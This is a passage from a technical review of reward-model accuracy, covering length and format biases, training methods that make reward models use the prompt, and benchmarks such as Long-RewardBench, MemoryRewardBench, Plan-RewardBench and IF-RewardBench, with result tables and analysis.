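| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 process model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

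The loss from removing the question, which Xu and colleagues describe as minor, looks larger when compared with the gain from selection. With four candidates, the smaller Skywork model improved the average by 1.8 points with the question and 0.9 without it, so removing the question halved the gain. With 16 candidates, the same model kept about four fifths of its gain without the question. The Llama outcome model kept about 70% of a much larger gain, which is better evidence that a reward model can often identify a good solution without the question.

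Small differences for the Skywork models may be noise. On MATH500, one of the four tests, the 1.5B model selected slightly better solutions without the question than with it at all three values of N. That test has 500 problems, so one percentage point is five problems.

These reward models still use the question when they have one. Replacing the numbers in the questions with random values often changed the scores more than deleting the questions did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Wrong questions made the Llama models' selections slightly worse than no selection at all, which couldn't happen so consistently if the scores depended only on the solutions.

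A likely explanation is that a mathematical solution often restates the question. If a solution says that 12 boxes hold six eggs each and then gets 72, a reader can check the arithmetic without seeing the problem. It is legitimate to prefer a solution because each step follows from the last, and this preference belongs largely in g. Answers A and B in the refund example don't repeat the refund policy, so a reward model can't tell which remedy is correct without seeing the policy. The mathematics results therefore can't show how well a reward model would do without a long system prompt.

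These results also seem to conflict with the experiment on QRM-Llama3-8B, where changing the prompt left the average preference about the same. The difference may come from the labels. A mathematics reward model learns to judge whether a solution is correct for a given problem, but a general one can match many of its labels by picking the more polished of two relevant responses. The two studies also measured different things, and an average can stay the same while preferences on individual prompts shift in opposite directions.

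### Length, early text and familiar formats

Length bias is the most familiar example of a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. In about 60% of the roughly 700,000 comparisons that Liu and colleagues used, the preferred response was the longer one. When a reward model trained on these comparisons chose the best of 64 responses, its choices averaged 2,992 characters. After the researchers changed the training data to weaken such cues, the average fell to 1,770. Longer answers often include more useful detail, so some preference for length is reasonable when the prompt sets no limit. But the shop's prompt limits emails to 80 words, so a reward model that still prefers longer answers will favour emails that break the limit.

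Length can be hard to separate from quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer detailed responses, which tend to be longer. It criticises earlier corrections for targeting a single type of bias or modelling only simple linear correlations.

Reward models can also learn a surprising amount from only the beginning of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated the responses in preference datasets but not the prompts, trained reward models on the truncated data, and tested them on RewardBench, a public test of pairwise accuracy. Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets in this table, and people wrote those in SHP.

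| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Using half of each response matched or nearly matched the results of using the full data. This is only indirect evidence about the prompt's role, because a response's first sentence can already show whether the request was understood. But it suggests that many comparisons in these datasets don't depend on checking the entire response against a list of requirements.

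The researchers also trained reward models on separate labels for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. With full responses, accuracy was highest on instruction following, at 91%. With only the first 20% of each response, it fell 17 points to 74%, while accuracy on the other three fell by four to eight points. Instruction following seems to depend more than the other qualities on the later text of a response. Answers A and B share the first 19 of their 49 words, so keeping only the first 40% would remove the difference between them. The last two rules on the shop's list, about inviting questions and signing off, also apply to the end of the email.

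A third preference is for a particular format. Wang, Shi and colleagues report in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when they used RLHF for industrial products, models tended to favour one format whatever the prompt asked for. They attribute this to the prompt-dependent amount that a reward model can add to its scores without changing its loss. Because the reward model reads the prompt and response as a single sequence, it can learn to associate this amount with the kind of response that usually follows the prompt.

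Suppose all the responses to one training prompt are academic papers and all the responses to another are short briefs. The reward model never compares a paper with a brief for the same prompt, so it can score papers much higher in general without increasing its loss. The error matters only later, when the policy is asked for a brief and writes a paper on the right subject. If the paper scores higher than a brief would, reinforcement learning will train the policy to write papers when users want briefs.

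One of the researchers' prompts asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, so it narrowly preferred the wrong format. The researchers then trained a reward model with an extra component that estimates the average score for each prompt and a penalty that keeps individual scores close to this estimate. The new model scored the advertisement at −4.19 and the article at −5.76. Subtracting the estimate from both scores can't change their order, so the improvement must come from training with the extra component and penalty. This is a single example with a small initial difference, but a company with strict format rules would notice the error.

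### Training against prompt-independent preferences

One way to make a reward model use the prompt is to add training pairs whose labels can't be predicted from general quality alone. Liu and colleagues built two kinds of these pairs by reusing responses from other prompts. In the first, a response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt. In the second, both responses were written for other prompts, and the pair is labeled a tie. A long, neatly formatted response to a different prompt loses or ties in these pairs, so length and formatting predict the label less reliably.

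This method can produce 14 new pairs for each original comparison, but many are too easy to be useful. The researchers sampled half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2, bringing the training set to 2.4 million pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was on difficult chat prompts, from 51.54% to 65.57%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suspect that superficial features already had less influence on mathematics and coding.

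In another experiment, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, and later to some of the candidates in a best-of-N test. The reward model trained on the extra pairs was less likely than the ordinary one to select a response because of this opening.

A reward model trained on these pairs learns to recognise the topic of a prompt, which is much easier than checking whether an answer meets the prompt's requirements. Answers A and B are both about Ms Hale's lamp, so either would easily score higher than a pasta recipe. The model could learn to rank all these pairs correctly and still miss the clause about store credit.

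Mao and colleagues keep the original pairs but change when the reward model trains on them. At each step, they calculate Δg for a batch of pairs and train first on those where g is only slightly higher for the preferred response, or is higher for the rejected one. They put the other pairs back for later, but only a limited number of times. In the invented dataset of 100,000 pairs, training only on the 16,750 where the rejected response has higher general quality would raise the share of long prompts from 5% to about 15%. It would also raise the share of mislabelled pairs, because careless labellers often mark the generally worse response as preferred.

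In their most relevant experiment, the researchers made a second version of half the comparisons in SHP by adding one sentence to the prompt. The sentence asked for a response as long or as short as possible, whichever made the originally rejected response the right answer. The same two responses therefore appeared with opposite labels, and only the prompt could explain the difference. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on this mixed data in the ordinary way averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when it trained only on the original comparisons. With the mixed data, its prompt-independent score had come to favour the responses that people originally rejected. The new training order raised the average on the mixed data to 51.6%. RewardBench doesn't test whether the reward model learned to apply the added instruction, so the recovery shows only that the conflicting labels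 did less damage.

On ordinary preference data, the same method raised the RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model from 72% to 82%. The researchers' own version of the *RRM* training method reached 77%.

Both groups also used their reward models to prepare data for DPO and tested the resulting policies on MT-Bench, which scores each turn of a two-turn conversation out of ten. The gains were larger in the second turn, where the prompt includes the previous exchange. Mao and colleagues raised the first-turn score from 7.83 to 8.44 and the second-turn score from 6.51 to 8.03. Liu and colleagues raised the first-turn score from 8.02 to 8.70 and the second-turn score from 6.33 to 7.87. The larger second-turn gains could mean that the new reward models made better use of earlier turns, but removing length bias may explain most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also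 tested ODIN, an older method that corrects only for response length, and its second-turn score was 8.13.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues start from the idea that a relevant answer should reveal what the question was. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Features that vary among the four responses, such as style, help little with this reconstruction. Reward-model training then uses the reconstruction error as an additional signal, making a larger correction for a pair if the preferred response also has the smaller error.

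The decoder chose the original response over a version rewritten in a different style 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at choosing between preferred and rejected responses, so its signal can't identify the better of two relevant answers by itself. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information that human labels don't contain. Adding the signal raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%.

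Reconstructing a prompt from the answer seems less suitable for long lists of rules. A good reply to Ms Hale obeys the rules against promising a date or mentioning other customers by leaving those things out, so it contains no trace of the rules. The decoder also reconstructs only one vector, taken from the prompt's last token, which may not preserve every clause in a 6,000-token policy. Lu and colleagues had a related problem with safety data. A refusal can look off topic next to a harmful answer that addresses the request directly, so they switched the signal off when it conflicted too strongly with the label.

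### Unfamiliar prompts and long prompts

Before these methods appeared, LeVine and others had tested the effects of unfamiliar prompts and responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). Reward models became less accurate as the data differed more from their training data. The researchers also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Unfamiliar prompts had relatively little effect on calibration. For unfamiliar responses, calibration was poor when the responses differed somewhat from the training data, because the models were overconfident, but excellent when the responses were very different.

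If accuracy falls on unfamiliar prompts while calibration holds up, confidence must have fallen as well. The reward models were therefore responding to the change, which would have been impossible if their scores did not depend on the prompt at all. A developer might be able to use low confidence to find prompts that need human review, but this would not help when a reward model fails to account for a requirement in a long prompt and gives the more attractive answer a higher score with high confidence.

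Most experiments on prompt-independent preferences don't compare short prompts with long ones. Xu and colleagues, for example, removed the question completely, and Mao and colleagues added a single sentence. Repeating the prompt-swapping test on pairs grouped by prompt length would provide part of that comparison. If a reward model had learned to use short prompts but not long ones, replacing a long prompt would change its preferences less than replacing a short one. Two newer tests measure accuracy directly, Long-RewardBench on long inputs and IF-RewardBench on prompts with many requirements.

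## Reward accuracy as the input grows longer

In October 2025, Tang and colleagues released Long-RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better response when the prompt contains up to 128,000 tokens. Several judge models do well on RewardBench, where prompts are short, but badly on Long-RewardBench. Skywork-Critic-8B picks the better response in 89.0% of RewardBench pairs but only 55.3% of the long ones. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B falls from 81.5% to 9.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain a score of 9.2%.

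### What Long-RewardBench contains

In 1,000 of the 1,900 items, the reward model picks the better of two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks two, three or four responses. The items cover seven kinds of task, including summaries, citations, safety, code, mathematics and questions about documents. Tang and colleagues took them from existing long-context tests that include a reference answer for each question.

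The researchers had several language models answer each question, then scored the answers with an automatic metric suited to the task instead of having people compare them. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. A correct summary worded differently from the reference can therefore score lower than a worse one that reuses its phrases.

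In half of the pairs, both responses come from the same model. The researchers made one response worse by adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text to the model's input or by cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context from it. For some document questions, they removed the passages that held the answer. A response written without the right passage can be just as fluent, like answer B in the refund example, so a reward model often has to check the context to find the mistake. The preferred response typically scored 40% to 80% higher on the metric, so the two responses should rarely be close in quality.

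### Does accuracy fall below 50% at 4,000 tokens?

The paper's main finding is that accuracy drops below 50% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, even for judge models with 70 billion parameters. In a preliminary test, Tang and colleagues evaluated four judge models on two tasks: questions about a single document, and reasoning about facts scattered through filler text. They used seven length bands up to 128,000 tokens, with 150 pairs in each. Below 1,000 tokens, Skywork-Critic-70B was right on almost all the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four models were below 50%, and none was consistently above 50% at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B got none of the reasoning pairs right at 128,000 tokens.

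The results for the full benchmark are less bleak. This table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge model got right:

| Judge model | RewardBench | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Long average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 81.5 | 41.4 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.9 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Hermes-3-70B | 78.5 | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
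| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.0 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 65.5 |

The researchers tested 12 models before giving any of them long-context training. Nine scored above 50% in the 4K band and seven in the 8K band, so the headline describes the preliminary tasks better than the whole benchmark. But at 128K, only three scored above 50%.

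Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B were far more accurate at 128K than at 4K. Changes in the mix of tasks seem to explain little of this gain. Safety makes up about 24% of the 4K items and none of the 128K items, while document questions rise from 12% to 46%. But weighting each model's task scores by the mix at each length predicts only a small rise for Gemini, from about 56% to 59%, and a fall for Qwen, from about 65% to 57%.

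More likely, the 128K pairs are easier for a model that can process them. Tang and colleagues later trained four models on long inputs in two stages, and all eight resulting versions also scored higher at 128K than at 4K. The kind of comparison also changes, because pairs of responses from the same model appear only from 16K upward. The bands therefore don't isolate the effect of length. Llama-3.3-70B's decline from 74.9% to 36.5% is still good evidence of a weakness, since Qwen2.5-72B improved on the same pairs.

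### Scores below chance

The zeros occur because neither OffsetBias nor Gemma 2 could read the longer items in full. Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which OffsetBias derives from, accept only about 8,000 tokens. Con-J-Qwen2-7B accepts 32,000 tokens and scored 0.8% at 128K. These scores don't measure judgement, but they greatly lower the averages, which count all six bands equally. OffsetBias's 9.2% is the mean of 41.4, 14.1 and four zeros.

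Hermes-3-70B is a harder case. It scored 20.4% at 32K, although the Llama 3.1 model behind it accepts 128,000 tokens. A judge model can lose points in this way by writing a verdict that the scoring program cannot read. If v is the share of readable verdicts and a is the accuracy among them, then

measured accuracy = v × a

If Hermes was guessing whenever it gave a readable verdict (a = 0.5), its score of 20.4% means that about 41% of its verdicts were readable. If 80% of its readable verdicts were correct, only about 26% of its verdicts were readable. Hermes would have failed at both judgement and format in the first case, and mostly at format in the second.

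Tang and colleagues attribute most of the below-chance scores to format problems. In the outputs they inspected, judge models often ignored the required format or the context, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. The paper doesn't report v, so readers can't tell from its scores how much judgement deteriorated.

Classifier reward models avoid the format problem because they always return a number. The researchers tested two, each with eight billion parameters. Averaged over the seven tasks, Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the better response in about 73% of pairs and GRM-Llama3-8B in about 58%, compared with 65% for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the judge models without long-context training. The paper doesn't break these results down by length, so we can't tell from them whether classifiers also become less accurate on longer inputs.

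The scores on the ranking items are hard to interpret because their definition doesn't match the listed chance levels. Tang and colleagues define the score as the share of positions that a reward model gets right. A random order gets one position right on average, so chance should be 33% with three responses and 25% with four. But they list chance as 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the odds of getting the whole order right. Nemotron-70B's 13.3% with four responses is therefore about half of chance if the score counts positions, but about three times chance if it counts only fully correct orders.

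With only two responses to rank, both definitions of chance accuracy give 50%, but Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 41.0% on 300 such items. Because it is a classifier, it can't lose points for a malformed verdict, so it must have preferred the response labeled as worse in most cases. Either it systematically misjudged these responses, or the automatic metrics often marked the wrong one as better.

The same results contain a rough test of short-prompt bias. Skywork-Critic-8B and Selene Mini both derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and neither had any long-context training as a judge:

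| Judge model | RewardBench | Long average | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 45.5 | 49.6 |
| Selene Mini | 82.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.0 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

Training on short comparisons improved both judges on short prompts and raised their average accuracy on long prompts by about ten points. Selene gained nearly as much on long prompts as on short ones. Skywork-Critic's gain on long prompts was about half its gain on short ones, and at 128K it scored below the model it was trained from. Part of the improvement may come from better-formatted verdicts. Short training data seems to have helped less reliably on long prompts than on short ones, rather than generally harming long-prompt accuracy.

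### Stretching the context window

Tang and colleagues tried to make the reward model Con-J-Qwen2-7B work on longer inputs by extending its context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One method was YaRN, which rescales the signals that encode each token's position in the sequence, so that distant positions fall within the range the model was trained on. The other was further fine-tuning on long examples.

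Both methods somewhat improved accuracy on long inputs but sharply reduced it on RewardBench. At 128K, the target length, the extended models also showed what the paper calls a strong "length-induced bias".

The training method may partly explain this result. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers padded or truncated training examples to reach the target length. Padding lengthens an input without adding content, so the reward model gets no practice searching long text, and truncation can remove the relevant passage. The experiment shows that a larger context window isn't enough, but it doesn't show that long-context training must reduce accuracy on short prompts.

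### Judging a model's running notes

Some systems read a long document or conversation in chunks and update their notes after each one. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judge models can assess those notes. The judge receives the original text, two sets of notes and the result each set led to. In some pairs, only one result is correct. In others, both are correct, but one set of notes is less accurate, concise or coherent.

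The benchmark has 2,400 pairs, with contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, divided equally among reasoning over long texts, understanding long conversations and writing long texts. The 13 judges were general language models, and all of them accept at least 128,000 tokens, so short windows can't explain the results. Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models:

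| Judge model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.7 | 66.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.1 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 26.4 |

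Of the 12 models with results by length, 11 were less accurate at 128K than at 8K, while Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.9% to 45.6%. Nine of the 12 did best at 16K or 32K. The paper's claim that performance "invariably declines" is therefore too strong.

The mix of tasks explains some of this pattern. If Claude Opus 4.5 had scored its average on each of the benchmark's ten settings at every length, its overall accuracy would have been about 70% at 8K, 78% at 16K and 74% at 128K. The rise at 16K therefore seems to come mainly from easier settings. Its actual accuracy at 128K was about five points below that estimate, which is close to the margin of error for the 349 pairs in that band. Length had at most a modest effect on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge in this test.

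Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, lost accuracy in both tests, about 30 points here and 38 in Long-RewardBench, which used different material. The paper gives two overall averages for the model, 57.6% and 52.9%, so the exact size of its decline is uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B reached 80.8% at 128K in Long-RewardBench but scored only 45.6% here, so its earlier result evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of long input.

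One weakness of the test is its labels, which the main text and appendix describe differently. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 90% when the worse notes lacked key information, but only about 50% when the two sets of notes differed in redundant or mistaken updates. In the main text, the worse notes in this second group are the ones with added noise, but under the procedure in the appendix, some are the ones with the mistaken updates removed. If the appendix is right, a judge that preferred the cleaner notes would lose points on those pairs.

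Tang and colleagues also presented the same pairs in both orders to detect judges that favour a position, since a judge that always picks the first response still gets about 50% on randomly ordered pairs. The judges' choices were fairly consistent when only one result was correct, but when both were correct and only the notes differed, they tended to favour whichever set of notes came first. Most of the models the researchers examined became inconsistent beyond 32K tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B was especially poor at 64K and 128K. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B stayed above 50% consistency at most lengths.

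For the writing tasks, the researchers varied how many of an instruction's constraints they included. Accuracy peaked when they included about a quarter of the constraints, then levelled off or fell, which suggests that the number of constraints may affect accuracy separately from input length.

### Judging the work of agents

Agents that call software tools produce another kind of long input. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent records. Each record contains the conversation, the agent's tool calls and their results. The two records in a pair have the same task and tools and are usually similar in length, so a reward model has to judge how well the agent worked.

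Language models labelled the pairs. As a check, two people independently judged 291 of them, with an agreement of 0.71 to 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested 21 reward models of three types:

| Type | Models | Average accuracy | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reward models | 6 | 52.8–69.2% | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
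| Judge models fine-tuned for judging | 3 | 65.0–66.5% | RRM-32B |
| General language models used as judges | 12 | 50.7–70.0% | Qwen-Plus |

Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judge models and more gradually for classifiers.

The collapse in accuracy beyond 32,000 tokens could reflect a handful of unusual cases, because few pairs of records are that long and the paper doesn't state how many. The longest single record, including the tool descriptions, has 29,622 tokens, so only a judge model that reads two records at once could receive more than 32,000. The hard multi-turn planning tasks have the longest records on average, at only about 6,500 tokens each.

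Measuring length by the number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | Judge models | Classifier reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

By this measure, classifiers do worst on the longest records, while judge models do better on the longest records than on the shortest. The mix of tasks also changes with the number of turns. Tasks that test whether an agent correctly avoids using a tool average only 2.2 turns, so they probably account for many of the shortest records.

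Wang and colleagues describe a failure that would matter for multi-layered business prompts. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long record if the earlier turns had gone well. The researchers report no rates for either pattern.

Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench corresponded to usefulness in a separate best-of-four test of tool use. Picking one of the four attempts at random scored 49.3, and perfect selection would have scored 61.5. Selection by Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, while selection by Llama-3.2-8B, which was near chance on the benchmark, scored 49.4.

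### Evidence from long responses

Another benchmark, *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, March 2026), produced better results for classifiers. It tested more than 20 reward models on responses that averaged about 3,000 tokens. In four of the five task types, the reward model had to pick the best of four responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier with only three billion parameters, came first with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 with 74.4%. But the long text in this benchmark is the response, y, so a reward model that does well on it can still miss a clause when the prompt contains a 6,000-token refund policy.

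The researchers also planted errors in responses to see where reward models would detect them. For each of 100 instructions, they generated responses at eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made 7,200 pairs of copies from these responses, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy and a similar but harmless passage at the same place in the other.

When tested as a judge, GPT-4o was accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but generally became less accurate as they grew longer. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle of a response than near the beginning or end. Skywork-Reward-8B, tested as a classifier, showed little change in accuracy with length, though it was better at detecting errors towards the end.

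The number of inserted errors rose with length, from one per 1,000-token response to eight per 8,000-token response, so longer pairs gave a reward model more chances to detect one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell despite this advantage, which strengthens the finding about judges. The classifier's steady accuracy is less impressive, because the extra errors could have offset a loss in sensitivity to each one.

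Huang and colleagues then tested whether the length of training responses affects performance. They created 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by response length, and fine-tuned classifiers and judge models on each group. On Long-form RewardBench, the classifiers did about equally well whichever group they had trained on, while judge models generally did better after training on longer responses.

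This is the strongest evidence here that a classifier can generalise from short training examples to long ones. It is close to a clean test for short-prompt bias, but the researchers varied the length of the responses instead of the prompts. A long prompt can contain new rules that determine which response is right, whereas a long response gives the classifier more text to judge for coherence, accuracy and style, which it could learn to do from shorter responses. The four groups may also have differed in topic or difficulty, since some questions call for longer answers than others.

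Repeating the experiment with four groups of prompts of different lengths would be straightforward in principle. The groups would need the same tasks, similar responses and equally reliable labels, with enough long prompts to detect a difference.

### Possible causes of the decline

A reward model may fail to focus on the relevant passage. Tang and colleagues examined this by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next one. They counted how often the tokens stating the relevant facts were among those with the most weight. They also used gradients to estimate how much each token influenced the output. Some influential tokens received little attention, while irrelevant text received a lot. This is consistent with the model failing to focus on the evidence, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't test whether increasing attention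 to the right passage improved the verdict.

One experiment in *MemoryRewardBench* comes closer to a test. Tang and colleagues gave judges notes with and without short labels for each update, such as "personal-communication". The labels consistently improved accuracy on long conversations. They may have helped the judges find the right entry, but they also summarized each update, which the judges would otherwise have had to do themselves.

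The best measurements of format loss come from Huang and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned judge models. When the judges had to pick the best of four long responses, 68.8% of Skywork-Critic-8B's answers were unusable, compared with 23.3% for RISE-Judge-32B and 7.9% for Selene Mini. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to pairwise comparisons, so the cause could be the number of responses rather than their length. Skywork-Critic-8B also scored almost zero on the ranking items in Long-RewardBench, including those with only two responses, while staying above 50% on the pairwise items. An unfamiliar task format can evidently harm performance as much as a long context. Developers could separate the two effects by publishing the share of unreadable verdicts at each length.

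The planted-error test is direct evidence of difficulty with the middle of an input, but it covers only one judge model and tests errors in the response rather than the prompt. In the refund example, the decisive clause is about two thirds of the way through the policy. Moving it to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt, with answers A and B unchanged, would test whether position matters there too. Huang and colleagues suspect that their classifier focused on later text because the two inputs in a training pair share an instruction and differ only in the response that follows. If so, a rule at the start of a system prompt could receive too little weight, but they didn't test this.

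Wang and colleagues think judge models probably lost accuracy more steeply than classifiers on Plan-RewardBench because a pairwise comparison puts both agent records in the judge's input. On the hard multi-turn tasks, that input averages roughly 11,700 tokens, compared with about 6,500 for a classifier scoring one record.

Testing this explanation requires running the same judge twice, once scoring each response separately and once with all the responses together. Huang and colleagues did this with long responses and found that scoring them separately was much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.8% with separate scoring and 73.6% when given all the responses together. But judges often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error, so the result is weak evidence about input length.

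A second response matters much less when the prompt is long and the responses are short. With the homeware shop's 6,000-token policy, a second 49-word email lengthens the judge's input by only about 1%.

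## Reward accuracy as the number of requirements grows

Even a short prompt can make responses hard to judge if it contains as many requirements as the homeware shop's. A judge has to find each requirement, check the response against it, and combine the results into a score or ranking, and it can make a mistake at any step.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge model decides, for each rule, whether an email meets it. It is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all 12 verdicts on one email are right is

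0.95^12 ≈ 0.54, or 54%

Comparing two emails takes 24 verdicts, and the judge gets all of them right only 29% of the time. To get all 12 verdicts on one email right 90% of the time, the judge would need to be about 99.1% accurate on each rule.

A wrong verdict doesn't always change the ranking. Answer A meets all 12 rules and answer B meets 11. If the judge ranks the answers by how many rules it marks each one as meeting, it puts A ahead 68% of the time, ties them 24% of the time and otherwise puts B ahead. If the seventh rule, about the permitted remedy, were the only rule, the same judge would put A ahead 90% of the time. Both answers meet the other 11 rules, so those rules only give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

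Real errors are correlated. Emails A and B share most of their wording, so a judge that misreads the rule about apologies would probably misread it for both, and the two errors would cancel. Overlooking a rule is worse. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its list. A judge that overlooks the seventh rule has no reason to prefer A, however carefully it checks the rest.

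### The share-of-requirements score

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to take the share of requirements that a response meets:

r = (1/n) × (j1 + j2 + … + jn)

Here n is the number of requirements, and each j is 1 if the response meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A scores 1 and B scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

This score weights all requirements equally, so offering the wrong remedy lowers it as much as signing the email "Customer Support". *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted version, which divides the total weight of the requirements met by the total of the positive weights. If the remedy had a weight of 5 and every other rule a weight of 1, B would score 11/16, about 0.69.

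Yes-or-no verdicts also produce many ties. Twelve equally weighted rules allow only 13 different scores, and B would tie with an email whose only fault is its signature. Zhang and colleagues found fewer ties when the judge rated each requirement from 0 to 10 instead.

### How IF-RewardBench works

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 models judge instruction following. The benchmark, released in March 2026, has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 continue an earlier conversation and 247 include a system prompt. The 842 instructions have an average of 5.4 requirements each, less than half as many as the shop's system prompt.

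All the responses to an instruction come from the same language model, which limits differences in style and writing quality. Scripts checked the requirements they could, and human annotators judged the rest. Two annotators judged each response, and another reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases. The first two agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67.

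The researchers then recorded a preference only if one response met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. Under this rule, A beats B. Suppose a third email, C, offers store credit but promises a date. B and C fail different requirements, so the benchmark would record no preference between them. This would be true even if C failed three requirements, although the share-of-requirements score would then put B ahead by 11/12 to 9/12. With this rule, the researchers don't have to decide which requirements matter most.

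Annotators reviewed the resulting pairs and kept 71.2% of them. They removed ambiguous pairs, especially those where the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality, or where the response that met fewer requirements was better written. The preferred response is the longer one in 49.35% of the final pairs, so favouring length does not improve accuracy. A score that ignores the prompt should be of little use on this benchmark. But the review also removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a reward model, in which the more polished response breaks a rule.

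### Rankings by people, judge models and reward models

Wen and colleagues measure ranking quality with Kendall's correlation. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A judge that orders eight pairs correctly and two incorrectly scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, random guessing averages 0, and a reversed ranking scores −1. The reported scores come from a variant that adjusts for ties, so converting them into percentages of correctly ordered pairs is only approximate.

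They tested models in two ways. With a checklist, the judge received a list of the requirements, gave a verdict on each in a single pass, and ranked the responses by the share met. Without one, general language models compared the responses two at a time, and the researchers turned the wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Classifier reward models ranked the responses by their scores. The table shows the correlations for some of the models:

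| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
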